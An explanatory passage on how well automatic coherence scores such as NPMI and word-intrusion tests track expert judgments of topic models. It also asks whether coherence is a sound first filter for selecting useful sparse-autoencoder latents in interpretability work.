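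None of the automatic scores was significantly correlated with how many experts could label a topic, or with how often they agreed on the label. The experts couldn't label a topic whose words were red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green and iron, although it had the ninth-highest NPMI of 60 topics. It might well have passed an intrusion test too, because half of its words are colours and an intruder like "senate" would stand out. But knowing that a topic contains colours is of little use to a political researcher.

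Another topic was easy to label, but the label was wrong. From the words law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect and legislation, the experts chose "Gun control". Two experts who read its most typical tweets called it "Foreign Interference Act". An intrusion test on the words can't detect this mistake, because the words suggest a theme and only the tweets show that it's the wrong one.

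When the researchers calculated NPMI from word counts in Australian news, it correlated strongly with the tweet results in two groups of topics. In the quarter of LDA's topics whose word and tweet labels matched best, topics with higher NPMI had closer matches (0.83). Among the topics whose tweets were hardest to label, those with higher NPMI were harder to label (−0.82). These groups had only about 15 and 9 topics, and the researchers ran many such tests, so neither result is strong evidence.

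In *ProxAnn*, people also apply their labels to seven new documents, rating how well each one fits and then ranking all seven. A topic scores well if the documents people think fit best are also those where the model gives the topic its largest shares.

Across 24 topics from Wikipedia, NPMI had a correlation of −0.15 with the results based on people's ratings. For topics from summaries of US bills, the correlation was 0.01. The Wikipedia result is more informative, because there one person's results correlated at 0.41 with those of the others. For the bills, that correlation was only 0.09, so people agreed too little for any score to predict their results well.

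LDA did at least as well as two newer methods, and BERTopic did worst. In the study of philosophy articles, BERTopic had the highest intrusion accuracy of six methods and LDA came fourth. The collections differed, so these results don't directly contradict each other. Both could plausibly be right because BERTopic puts each document into a single group, and the words for a group can be coherent even if the group leaves out documents that belong there. A word intrusion test would not detect those omissions. Giving people the same topics for both tasks would show how often this happens.

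### Coherence as a first filter

The best defence of coherence tests is that they can quickly remove the worst candidates, leaving researchers to find the useful features among the rest. An SAE can have 100,000 latents, and nobody has time to run careful experiments on all of them. *ProxAnn* cites earlier work that treats coherence as a precondition for a useful topic model, and Doogan and Buntine expect coherence scores to play an important role despite their results.

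Filtering by coherence helps only if it keeps a larger share of the useful latents than of the others. Suppose 200 of 10,000 latents would help with a task, and a researcher has time to examine 1,000. A random choice would include about 20 useful ones. If a coherence test removes half of all the latents but keeps 180 of the useful ones, a random 1,000 of those left would include about 36 useful ones. If the test keeps only 100 of the useful ones, the researcher would still find about 20, the same as without the test.

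To justify the filter, researchers therefore need to test some low-scoring features as well as high-scoring ones. They should judge usefulness by something that doesn't depend on the same description, such as whether changing the feature fixes an error. They should also compare the coherence test with other filters that take similar effort. For steering, an obvious alternative is to measure how much a feature changes the next token, since this directly tests its effect on the output.

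The existing evidence gives the idea some support. In the attempt to rewrite part of Pythia, descriptions with higher detection scores were better at predicting both when latents were active and when they weren't. Replacing the highest-scoring latents also did less damage than replacing random ones. The correlation of 0.30 with steering also supports the idea, although it compares whole SAEs, whereas a filter has to choose among latents. But the random networks show that a filter based on description scores can let through many latents that training didn't produce.

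The case for filtering by coherence is strongest when a person has to read the feature to use it. A historian can't sort documents with a topic that makes no sense to them, however well it predicts words. A program that steers a model or detects harmful requests can use features that no person understands, so filtering by coherence could discard the ones that work best. Even for human readers, a low cut-off is safer than a high one. Only 23% of raters found the intruder in the property-listings topic, but a researcher studying the housing market would probably want to keep it.
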